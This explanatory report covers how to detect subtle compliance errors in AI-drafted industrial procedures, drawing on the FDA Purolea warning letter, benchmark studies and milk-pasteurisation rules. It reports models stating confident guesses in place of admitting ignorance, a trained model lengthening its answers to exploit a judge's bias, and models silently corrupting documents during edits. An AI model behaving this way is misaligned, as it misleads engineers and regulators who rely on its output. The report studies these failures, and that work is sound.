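# Detecting subtle non-compliance in AI-generated technical procedures and standards

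## What compliance means for a technical procedure, and when a breach is subtle

Manufacturers, laboratories and engineering firms rely on written procedures, and some now use language models to write the first drafts. A draft complies if it meets every requirement that applies to the work it describes. Subtle non-compliance is a breach that leaves the document looking complete, consistent and professional. For example, the steps may be in order and the headings may match the house template, but one limit is wrong or a necessary test is missing. Such breaches need to be found before anyone carries out the procedure.

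### The Purolea letter

The best-known public case is Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug plant in Livonia, Michigan, that makes homeopathic products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected it from 28 to 30 October 2025. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, sets out the findings. The firm had told investigators that it used AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with some independence) to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote its product specifications (the tests a drug must pass, with their limits), its procedures, and its master production records (the templates for each batch's record). The firm did not review what the agents wrote, which is itself a violation.

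The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When they raised this, the owner said she had not known it was legally required because the AI agent never told her. *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, Hubmayr's commentary for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, centers its account of the case on that reply.

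The letter is weak evidence about AI-written documents. FDA did not quote the documents or list any errors in them, and it redacted the places where the tool's name may have appeared. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), took the documents to be "completely inaccurate" and guessed that the firm had used a commercial off-the-shelf tool, but FDA made neither finding in the letter.

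FDA also did not publish what the owner had asked the agent, which matters for judging where the failure lay. A model asked for a master production record could return a sound one that doesn't mention process validation, because validation is separate work with separate paperwork. Every document in the folder could then be correct even though the validation paperwork was missing. *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), a commentary by lawyers in National Law Review, describes a firm that used software to learn FDA's requirements as well as to meet them. On that reading, the failure was at least partly in the advice the firm received.

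The Purolea breach may not have been subtle. The inspectors found it in a three-day visit, along with insects and leaves inside the plant and finished products that the firm had released without microbiological testing. Richardson called the problems "so rudimentary" that, in her view, nobody at the firm knew enough to see that the AI was wrong. BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* reports that James Boiani, another FDA lawyer, considered it a traditional enforcement action in which AI was heavily involved. A trained quality manager would have noticed the missing validation at once, but someone who had never heard of process validation had no way to notice it, so subtlety depends partly on the reader. Defining subtlety by the look of the document, as above, makes it possible to compare different readers and tools on the same text.

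FDA's correspondence gives little idea of how common such cases are. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), a preprint available in abridged form, searched FDA's warning letters for the phrase "Artificial Intelligence", cross-checked the results against a database that also indexes inspection reports, and reviewed five documents. In each one, the AI remark was one of eight or nine observations and appeared alongside more severe and better-established violations. The Purolea letter was the first in which FDA's drug centre named AI as a contributing factor when it found a finished medicine "adulterated", the legal term for a drug made under conditions that break the rules. Earlier warning letters on AI concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*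 (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

The true count is at least five and probably well above that. A keyword search misses any letter that lacks the phrase. More important, an inspector can write about AI drafting only if someone discloses it or leaves traces of it, and at Purolea the firm told the investigators. If a plant's AI-written procedures contained a wrong limit and its staff did not mention the AI, FDA's records would show the wrong limit but not the AI's role.

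### From the standard to the running process

The vocabulary of compliance comes from regulated industry, but a restaurant kitchen can illustrate every term. A restaurant that cooks soup in the afternoon and serves it the next day has to cool it quickly, because bacteria multiply in lukewarm soup.

A technical procedure is an ordered set of instructions for a technical task, with the values, limits and checks needed to carry it out. In the kitchen, the procedure is the sheet on the wall: pour the soup into shallow pans, refrigerate them, stir, and measure the temperature. A standard is a published set of requirements that a standards body issues or a regulator adopts. The restaurant's standard is the food-safety code that the city health department enforces.

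A requirement is a single condition that a procedure, product or process must meet to comply. For example, a food code might require soup to cool from 57 °C to 21 °C within two hours. In legal texts the word "shall" usually marks a requirement, and a short sentence can contain more than one. Under section 211.100 of the US drug-manufacturing rules (*Written procedures; deviations*, in FindLaw's copy), any deviation from a written procedure "shall be recorded and justified", which is two requirements. A form with a box for what happened but none for why it was acceptable looks complete but meets only the first.

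Validation is documented evidence that a process or method gives the required result under the conditions in which people will use it. To validate the cooling sheet, the cook would follow it several times with the largest pot, on a hot evening, with the refrigerator full, and record the temperatures. A trial with two litres of soup on a quiet morning would also produce accurate temperatures, but it would not show that the sheet works on a busy Saturday night.

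Official definitions of process validation differ in ways that matter when drafting a plan. The US rules for medical devices, as quoted in RAPS's *The Medical Device Validation Handbook*, require objective evidence that a process consistently yields results that meet specifications set in advance. FDA's guidance for drug makers, *Process Validation* (2011), includes collecting and evaluating data from process design through commercial production. A company that ran a successful trial and then stopped looking at its data might satisfy the device definition but would fall short of the drug one. *The Medical Device Validation Handbook* criticizes the definitions for lacking specificity and leaving companies to interpret the rules.

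In the Purolea case, FDA cited section 211.100 for the missing process validation, though the word "validation" does not occur in that section. *Written procedures; deviations* (2019), as the section is titled in the Code of Federal Regulations, calls for written procedures "designed to assure" that drugs have the properties claimed for them. FDA reads this as a duty to show that the process does what its designers intended. Someone who compared a draft with the rule phrase by phrase would miss this requirement unless they knew how FDA applies the rule.

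Process control consists of the measurements, limits and responses that keep a running process in its required state. On the cooling sheet, these might be a temperature reading after one hour, a limit of 35 °C, and an instruction to move the pans to an ice bath if the soup is warmer than that. The control fails if any of the three is missing. Without the limit, for example, the cook can't tell whether the reading is too high, and without the instruction, the cook may not know what to do about it.

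Validation shows that a process can work, and process control keeps it working as conditions shift. BioSpace's *Alkem draws FDA warning letter over dissolution, complaint-handling lapses* describes a case in which both went wrong, with no reported AI involvement. The Indian drug maker Alkem had evidence from a 2021 feasibility study that excipients (the inactive ingredients of a tablet) from new suppliers made certain tablets dissolve markedly more slowly. A batch made with them in July 2022 did dissolve more slowly, but the company did not investigate until March 2025, almost three years later, when batches failed their release tests outright. FDA concluded that the process was not in a state of control. It also found that Alkem had set or changed process parameters without adequate scientific justification, and suggested that the company's validation programme was deficient.

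### Kinds of subtle error

Omission is the kind the Purolea owner described. The writer leaves out a required step, condition, limit or qualifier, and the remaining text still reads as complete. The cooling sheet, for example, could go straight from measuring after an hour to labelling the pans, with no mention of the ice bath. Nothing on the page is false, so a reader who checks each line for truth will pass all of them. Only someone who already has a list of what should be there can see that an item is missing.

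A wrong value is subtle when it looks plausible. The sheet allows four hours for the soup to cool to 21 °C, where the code allows two. Any cook would question a limit of forty hours, but four hours is an ordinary time for cooling soup. A torque, dose or sampling interval can be wrong in the same way if it lies within the usual range for such quantities but outside the range allowed in this case.

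Sometimes a procedure is faulty because it relies on the wrong source. FDA's 2011 guidance replaced the agency's 1987 guideline. A validation plan based on the 1987 text would cite a real FDA document with the correct title and date, and anyone who looked up the reference would find it, but the plan would follow withdrawn guidance. A current source can also be wrong if it covers a different product, country or type of equipment.

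Unstated assumptions are harder to find, because the procedure may be right wherever the assumption holds. The cooling sheet works for pans five centimetres deep, but if it doesn't give that depth, a cook with deeper pans can follow every step and still break the two-hour requirement. Alkem's tablets are an industrial example. If a process depends on the properties of one supplier's ingredients, changing suppliers alters the result even though the written steps stay the same.

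Readers who check a document one page at a time miss contradictions between distant steps. Suppose step 2 starts the two-hour cooling clock when the cook turns off the burner, but step 14 has the cook record the start time as the moment the pans enter the refrigerator. Each step makes sense on its own, but together they let the kitchen log two hours for cooling that took two hours and forty minutes.

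The categories overlap. A draft based on a superseded edition may contain a wrong value as a result, and an unstated assumption is also an omitted condition. If researchers counting errors by kind classify such cases differently, they will report different totals for similar drafts.

Fabricated content is a separate problem, though the same draft may contain it. Joseph Morwald, a consultant interviewed by Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), reported significant examples of completely fabricated references in companies' documentation, but gave no figures. A fabricated reference can fool a hurried reader, but anyone who searches for the cited document will find that it doesn't exist. The same search would not expose the problem with the 1987 guideline, because that document is real.

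Deliberate deception differs from subtle error in its cause. A person or a model could write a wrong limit deliberately or by mistake, and the text would be the same. Whether a procedure complies depends on the procedure and the requirement, so the definitions here do not refer to what the model intended, or to whether a model can intend anything.

### How to score a check

A check is anything that flags items in a document as suspect, such as a human reviewer, a second model, or a program that compares values with a database. Three fractions describe how well a check performs.

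Detection rate = real errors flagged ÷ all real errors

False-alarm rate = correct items flagged ÷ all correct items

Precision = real errors flagged ÷ all items flagged

Statisticians also call the detection rate recall or sensitivity. Suppose a procedure contains 200 statements, of which 20 are wrong, and a check flags 15 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. Its detection rate is 15/20, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate is 18/180, or 10%. Its precision is 15/33, or about 45%, so the reviewer wastes time on slightly more than half of the flags.

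A detection rate means very little on its own, because a check that flags every line finds every error. Precision, the share of flagged statements that are actually wrong, falls as drafts improve, even when the check stays just as good. Suppose a check catches three quarters of the errors in a draft and flags a tenth of the correct statements. In a good draft with 4 wrong statements in 200, it catches 3 errors and also flags about 20 of the 196 correct statements, so its precision is only 3/23, or 13%. Subtle errors are likely to be sparse in a competent draft, so a precision figure means little unless the study also gives the share of items that were wrong.

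The detection rate is also hard to calculate, because it depends on how many errors the document contains, and nobody knows that for a real procedure. Researchers either plant errors in a correct document or have experts review a sample and treat the experts' list as complete. Planting errors gives an exact count, but the planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those models make unprompted. Expert review finds the models' own errors, but any that the experts miss are left out of the count, which makes every check look better than it is.

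Omissions complicate the count further, because a missing step is not one of the 200 statements. To measure how well a check detects omissions, researchers have to count requirements instead of statements and determine whether the procedure covers each one. Researchers who count only statements can report a high detection rate for a check that would not have flagged Purolea's paperwork.

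## How language models come to write fluent procedures with errors in them

Errors in a procedure can come from both the model's training and its use. A model learns how procedures look before it learns what they should contain, and later training tends to reward confident guesses over admitting ignorance. In use, a model may follow faulty material it was given or introduce errors while revising a correct document. Researchers have measured these effects on how-to instructions, exam questions, software tasks and office files, which resemble industrial procedures to varying degrees.

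### Form before validity

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The procedures in that text share a layout of numbered steps, usually with one action in each. Their contents have much less in common. For example, knowing how long to cool soup doesn't help predict the correct torque for a bolt.

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, measured layout and content separately. They used GPT-4.1 to extract 351,000 procedures of 5 to 15 steps from 980,000 how-to web pages, covering 14 topics that include cooking, law and industrial work. They set aside 7,000 procedures, 500 per topic, as a test. For each one, a model receives a goal, a list of resources and a number of steps, and must write exactly that many one-sentence steps. A small judge model, which agreed with human annotators about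 80% of the time, then compares the result with the original and checks for critical failures, which are faults that keep the user from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. A model's score is the percentage of its procedures with no critical failure.

To see when each skill develops, Chang and colleagues tested saved copies of Olmo, a family of open models, from different points in training. The results for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 were:

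| Point in training | Wrong number of steps | Repeats a step word for word | No critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 9.4% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 17.1% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| After all later training | 1.7% | 0.0% | 42.5% |

A tenth of the way through pretraining, the model almost always wrote the right number of steps, but about five in six of its procedures had a critical failure. From then until the end of pretraining, formatting errors barely changed, while the share of valid procedures nearly doubled. Formatting errors took longer to level off in smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter version still wrote the wrong number of steps 7% of the time at 40% of the way through pretraining.

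Step counts and repeated phrases are crude measures of form, and a document can score well on both without looking professional. But they do show that a model can produce well-formed lists long before it can reliably fill them with the right steps.

Much stronger models have the same gap. GPT 5 scored 68, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56, so between a third and almost half of their procedures had a critical failure. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scores are also somewhat noisy because the reference procedures came from ordinary web pages. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check whether each reference would achieve its goal, and 3.4% failed the check.

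Longer procedures fail more often. For GPT 5, each additional step multiplied the odds of a clean procedure by about 0.85, after allowing for topic, number of resources and wordiness. At that rate, if GPT 5 succeeded on 68% of procedures of a certain length, it would succeed on about 48% of procedures with five more steps. This may be partly because longer tasks are harder and partly because each added step is another place for an error. The test stops at 15 steps, and many plant procedures are longer.

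In a small qualitative review, Chang and colleagues found that most failures were omitted actions, missing parameters such as times or temperatures, wrong values, unsafe or invalid actions, or steps that contradicted each other. In one example, the task was to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment in five steps. In the reference procedure, the seller notifies the co-owners, waits 30 days in case they want to buy the share themselves, and only then sells to an outsider.

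Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the wait. In its procedure, the seller has a notary draft the notification, posts it, keeps the receipt, and then signs the transfer. It wastes the last of its five steps on the seller receiving the registered document and a transaction receipt, which would happen anyway. The notary and the receipts still make the procedure look careful.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5 both passed this task, although neither specified 30 days. Claude referred to "the statutory waiting period" and GPT 5 to "a stated deadline". Someone following either version would know that a time limit applied but would have to look up how long it was.

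### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of the four at OpenAI, give a statistical explanation for factual errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only get one right if it has met that birthday in training. This explanation fits procedures that are laid out correctly but contain errors, because layout follows patterns as spelling does, while many of the limits and exceptions are more like birthdays.

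The mathematical argument links writing to the simpler task of recognising errors. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them wrong, and a program that has to label each one. Any language model can do this job if the program labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

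Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the model's error rate on the labelling task ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong responses. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies (miscalibration). Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small.

The answer to a question about a waiting period could be anything from 1 to 365 days. The correct number and "I don't know" both count as valid, and the other 364 answers are wrong, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is only 2/364. If the model mislabels a quarter of the statements about such periods, and δ is negligible, at least 49% of its own answers will be wrong. Writing an answer is harder than labelling one because the model has to avoid all 364 wrong answers.

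Under the theory, a model's error rate after pretraining on facts with no pattern should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A limit from an obscure standard may also appear only once in the training data, or not at all.

Technical limits are less arbitrary than birthdays. A legal waiting period, for example, is far more likely to be 30 days than 211, so a model that has learned this will guess correctly more often than it would with a birthday. When it is wrong, it will tend to write another common period, such as 14 or 60 days.

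Researchers disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate (produce confident false output) on some inputs. If that is correct, developers can manage and disclose the errors but can't eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database, using a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise responding "I don't know". Such a system would have limited use for drafting, but drafting software could similarly leave a marked blank wherever it lacked a source for a value.

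### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Developers rarely see a model leave such blanks, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on scoring. After pretraining, developers train a model further and compare it with its competitors on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

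Guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore earns a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero. To maximize its score, a model with a 20% chance of getting a torque right should state the torque, and it gains nothing by adding that it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, in which a language model grades replies against a rubric, gave partial credit but could still rank that reply below a fair answer that contained a fabrication.

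They propose that benchmarks penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. A model would be told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and would lose t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score for guessing is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and guessing the torque at 20% confidence has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 9 = −7. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

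In a factory, the consequences of blanks and errors are closer to the second scoring rule than the first. A reviewer can see a blank in a draft, and somebody can fill it by phoning the equipment manufacturer, whereas a wrong torque value may ruin a batch or injure someone.

Human preferences push in the same direction as benchmarks. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* adds that raters prefer replies that agree with them. An engineer who asks for a procedure based on a mistaken assumption may therefore get a polished procedure instead of a more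 useful correction.

The how-to test built by Chang and colleagues also gives little credit for restraint, because it counts refusals and severe vagueness as critical failures. When the task was a laboratory protocol for repairing nicked plasmids (small rings of DNA), GPT 5 declined to give step-by-step instructions and offered general guidance, which scored the same as a protocol with a dangerous error. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the steps but underspecified the temperature programme, and it also failed. A model that invented a complete temperature programme would have had some chance of passing.

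Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but not how many of the errors in real documents result from it. Their argument explains wrong values better than omissions, because a model that has to write a number may be unsure which one is right. Gemini's procedure for selling the apartment leaves out the waiting period, so it contains no guess about how long the period is.

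### Faulty guidance in the prompt

When companies ask a model to write a procedure, they usually supply a template, an older procedure or a list of steps to follow. Any of these may be out of date or meant for different equipment. The request itself can also rest on a physically impossible engineering premise.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much bad guidance harms a model that could do well without it. Three recent models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2, each attempted the same tasks in mathematics, software engineering, web research and the use of office tools with no guidance, with a useful plan, and with a plausible but misleading plan. Another language model wrote the plans, and a separate verifier confirmed that the misleading ones were relevant and plausible and that none of the plans gave away the answer.

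The misleading plans lowered the score in all 12 combinations of model and task, by between 2.3 and 43.3 percentage points. The largest drops were in mathematics, where Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 76.7% of the problems on its own and 33.3% with a bad plan, and GLM 5.2 fell from 80% to 40%. On the other tasks, the drops ranged from 2.3 to 13.3 points. The smaller drops call for caution, because scores in mathematics, software and web research move in steps of 3.3 points. This suggests about 30 problems per task, so a drop of 3.3 points may be a single problem.

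Useful plans raised the score in 8 of the 12 combinations, so the models' problem was failing to reject bad plans, not working from a plan in general.

Guidance that starts well and then goes wrong is probably the more common case in industry, for example when a company updates the first half of a procedure and forgets the rest. Wang and colleagues gave models either a plan with good early steps and misleading later ones, or the good early steps alone. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the models did worse when the misleading steps were included. The difference was 36.7 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash on mathematics. An incomplete template may therefore be safer than one completed carelessly.

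Using a larger model did not solve the problem. In tests of the open Qwen3 models on competition mathematics problems, bad plans lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 20 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 26.7 points. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored slightly higher with the bad plans, but its baseline was only 17%, so its score could not have fallen far.

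Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on examples that paired a misleading plan with a correct solution. Bad plans then lowered its score by 6.7 points, down from 20. But good plans, which had raised its score by 13.3 points, now lowered it by 3.3. The model had apparently learned to disregard plans in general. Further training that rewarded only correct answers restored about half of the benefit from good plans and most of the harm from bad ones.

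This trade-off would be awkward in compliance work, where a drafting model needs to disregard an outdated template but closely follow the current standard, and the two may look alike. In the experiments, a model could sometimes notice that a plan was bad because the mathematics stopped working, but a procedure based on a superseded guideline gives no such signal.

### Damage during editing

Errors can also enter a correct procedure during revision. When asked to convert the units, split a long document into one file per machine, or reorder the sections to match a new template, a model often writes out the whole document again, including the lines nobody asked it to change.

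*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, 2026) measured the resulting damage. The researchers collected real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, subtitling and recipes, and devised edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a fresh session. If the model makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original, so the researchers don't need an expert to write a correct answer for every edit.

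Each test consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on a document of a few thousand words, with some related but irrelevant files in the prompt. For every field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the content and compares it with the original. In recipes, the program ignores a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg of butter but heavily penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. A score of 100 means that all the content survived. They tested 19 models from six developers, with results that include the following:

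| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. About 80% of the total loss came from what Laban and colleagues call critical failures, which are drops of at least 10 points in one round trip. Between these drops, a model might return the document almost perfectly several times in a row.

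This makes the problem easy to miss in a trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in the first round trip in only 6.5% of runs. A quality manager who tried it once on each of five documents would have about a 71% chance of seeing no critical failures. A short trial is also a poor way to choose between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two edits but were almost 16 points apart after 20.

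The better models' errors were also harder to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly introduced mistakes into content they kept. Counting the steps before and after an edit would catch a deleted step, but not a changed temperature in step 17 of a procedure that still has all 40 steps.

Several conditions made the damage worse:

- Longer documents suffered more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.
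- Irrelevant files in the prompt lowered GPT 5.4's final score from 77.8 to 71.5.
- Edits that restructured the whole document, such as splitting, merging or sorting items into categories, caused more errors than local changes to the text.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing them and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits. The tools allowed the models to search and replace text, but they often wrote out the whole file anyway. The researchers note that their set-up was not state of the art, so a well-designed editing system could do better.

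Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the study as a controlled evaluation of how well information survives long tasks. In IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?*, Laban said that the experiment was designed to stress-test chains of edits and that its figures "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction". Few people would make 20 major edits to a procedure without looking at it. Two edits are closer to ordinary use, and at that point the three best models had lost 3 to 6% of the content. Newer models may lose less, since the GPT family's score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

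In another respect, the scores are too lenient for compliance work, because they measure how much of a document survives editing, and a single wrong line may make a procedure non-compliant. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields, and Python code was the only field where most models met it. If the score were simply the percentage of statements that remained correct, a procedure with 200 statements could score 98 with 4 of them wrong.

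### How far training helps

The most direct remedy is to train models on valid procedures, but the results depend heavily on the training method. Chang and colleagues first trained small models to imitate reference procedures word for word. Among models that had already had instruction training, this lowered scores by 1.2 to 8.2 points. Imitation rewards a model for matching the reference's wording, and a draft can match most of that wording while omitting an essential step.

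Reinforcement learning worked better. In this method the model writes several procedures for the same goal, the judge checks each for critical failures, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters gained between 10 and 13 points on the 7,000-item test:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 | 48.6 |
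| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3 | 37.9 |

More than half of the procedures from each model still contained a critical failure afterwards, and stricter judges found more failures. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same outputs, Qwen3 8B's score still rose, from 20.1 to 28.1, but nearly three quarters of its procedures failed. The improvement is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute score, which depends on how strict the judge is.

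The training also showed how easily a model can raise its score from a judge without improving much. Chang and colleagues had rewarded the model for staying close to the length of the reference procedure. When they removed this reward, Qwen3 8B's procedures grew to about one and a half times the reference length, and its score jumped to 67, almost level with GPT 5. They attribute the jump to the judge's bias towards longer answers. A company that trained a drafting model against an automatic checker could get longer procedures in the same way and mistake them for better ones.

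Reinforcement learning seems to draw on knowledge the model already has. Chang and colleagues applied the same training to copies of Olmo 3 7B from different stages of pretraining. The reinforcement-learning step added 3.6 points to the copy taken a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the fully pretrained copy. If the gains had come from practice in formatting, the early copy should have improved about as much.

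Repeatedly training a model on the source documents improved its procedures surprisingly little. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues varied how many times particular web pages appeared late in Olmo 3 7B's training, then tested the model on the procedures from those pages. Its score rose from 14.0 with no exposures to 16.5 with ten. Meanwhile, its perplexity on the pages (roughly, the number of likely next words at each point) fell from 10.4 to 1.4, so it could predict their wording almost exactly. Training a model on a company's own standards therefore may not make the procedures it writes follow them.

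Industrial procedures were among the hardest for every model that the researchers compared by topic. These procedures came mostly from trade sites on electrical work, construction, plastics and metal fabrication. Qwen3 8B scored 25.8 on them before reinforcement learning and 36.6 afterwards, its lowest score among the 14 topics both times.

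## Where the errors sit: standards, validation and process control

A procedure can go wrong in how it uses a standard, in the evidence that its process works, or in the limits that keep the process in its required state. Milk pasteurisation can illustrate all three kinds of error because its rules are short, public and numerical.

*Mandatory pasteurization for all milk and milk products in final package form* (2026), a US federal rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires dairies to heat "every particle" of milk to one of several temperatures and hold it there continuously for a set time. A common choice is 161 °F (72 °C) for 15 seconds. If the product contains at least 10% fat or any added sweetener, the temperature must be 5 °F (3 °C) higher. EU rules require at least 72 °C for 15 seconds, or an equivalent treatment.

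### Citing the wrong rule

A draft may rely on an old edition of a rule, such as FDA's 1987 guideline on process validation. A model writing for a British dairy might draw on *Requirements for milk used for the manufacture of milk-based products*, a schedule to a 1995 UK law, which gives 71.7 °C for 15 seconds, 0.3 °C below the current European minimum. A reviewer who checked the official page would find the same number, because the page shows only the original version of the law.

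Old editions often stay online beside new ones. FDA's *Grade “A” Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* (2015), a model law that US states can adopt, is still on the agency's website, although FDA has published at least one newer revision, from 2023. Even a correct citation may not identify the edition. The EU's food-hygiene regulation dates from 2004, but EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database, has an amended version dated 18 November 2025. If a draft cites only "Regulation 853/2004", a reviewer can't tell which version the model used.

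A current rule may also come from the wrong jurisdiction. Michigan Tech's *Proceed with Caution* (2026), a set of slides for safety staff, warns that models apply federal workplace-safety rules in states with stricter ones, and blend US rules with Canadian ones. The slides give no data on how often this happens, but it could easily happen with milk rules. Indiana requires the higher temperature for fatty or sweetened milk, and also for concentrated milk and products with at least 18% total solids. A procedure based on the federal rule alone could therefore underheat an unsweetened, high-protein milk in Indiana.

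Finally, the draft may cite the right body of law but the wrong clause. Federal regulations contain several definitions of pasteurisation. The section on packaged milk has separate figures for eggnog, eCFR has another definition for milk shipped into the country, and eCFR's *Pasteurization of the mix* (2026) covers the mix for frozen desserts:

| Product | Slow method | Fast method |
|---|---|---|
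| Packaged milk | 145 °F for 30 minutes | 161 °F for 15 seconds |
| Packaged milk with at least 10% fat or added sweetener | 150 °F for 30 minutes | 166 °F for 15 seconds |
| Milk or cream shipped into the US | 143 °F for 30 minutes | 161 °F for 15 seconds |
| Eggnog | 155 °F for 30 minutes | 175 °F for 25 seconds, or 180 °F for 15 seconds |
| Frozen dessert mix | 155 °F for 30 minutes | 175 °F for 25 seconds |

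A model could apply a whole row from this table to the wrong product, or combine figures from different entries. "Heat the eggnog to 175 °F for 15 seconds" is ten seconds too short, but someone who searched the eggnog rule for each number separately would find both.

### Changing the strength of a requirement

Standards bodies use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. In everyday English, "the operator should record the temperature" sounds like a polite order, so a model that rewrites a stiff clause in a friendlier tone can turn a requirement into a recommendation. An operator could then leave the temperature unrecorded and still comply with the procedure.

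If a draft does the opposite and turns a recommendation into a "shall", staff who reasonably depart from it will have broken their own procedure. A US drug maker would then have to record and justify each departure.

A draft can also weaken a requirement by dropping a qualifier. "Heat the milk to 72 °C for 15 seconds" is a natural summary of the federal rule, but it leaves out three conditions:

- Without "every particle", a dairy could meet the instruction on average while some of the milk passed through too quickly.
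- Without "continuously", two spells of eight seconds would count as 16 seconds.
- Without the note on fat and sweeteners, the same instruction would apply to chocolate milk, which needs 75 °C.

Qualifiers of this kind can be hard to guess from general knowledge. *Milk and milk products for human consumption*, a provision in UK law, permits the usual treatment of 72 °C for at least 15 seconds, among others, but requires a dairy to apply it twice if the milk has a pH of 7.0 or above. An AI-generated procedure based only on the usual rule would leave out the pH condition.

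### Standards behind a paywall

Milk rules are law, so anyone can read them, but many industrial standards have to be bought, and a model may never have been trained on their full text. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular standard was included, because most developers don't publish a list of their training documents.

Free material about a paid standard is often partial or provisional. A reseller's page for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for AI applications* (2024), for example, shows a sample of the final draft. Models trained on such pages may reproduce a standard's title, scope and vocabulary much more accurately than its limits and test conditions.

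Drafts are a further risk because their wording can change before publication. According to its front page, a draft amendment to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) may not be referred to as an International Standard until it is published. A model trained on the draft could still reproduce one of its clauses under the published standard's number.

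Copyright may rule out the obvious remedy of buying the standard and putting it in the prompt. IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for IEC and ISO technical committees* (2026) tells committee members not to put copyrighted work into AI tools that lack a suitable licence, including tools they pay for themselves. The guidance doesn't cover engineers who buy standards for their own plants, but their purchase terms may impose similar limits.

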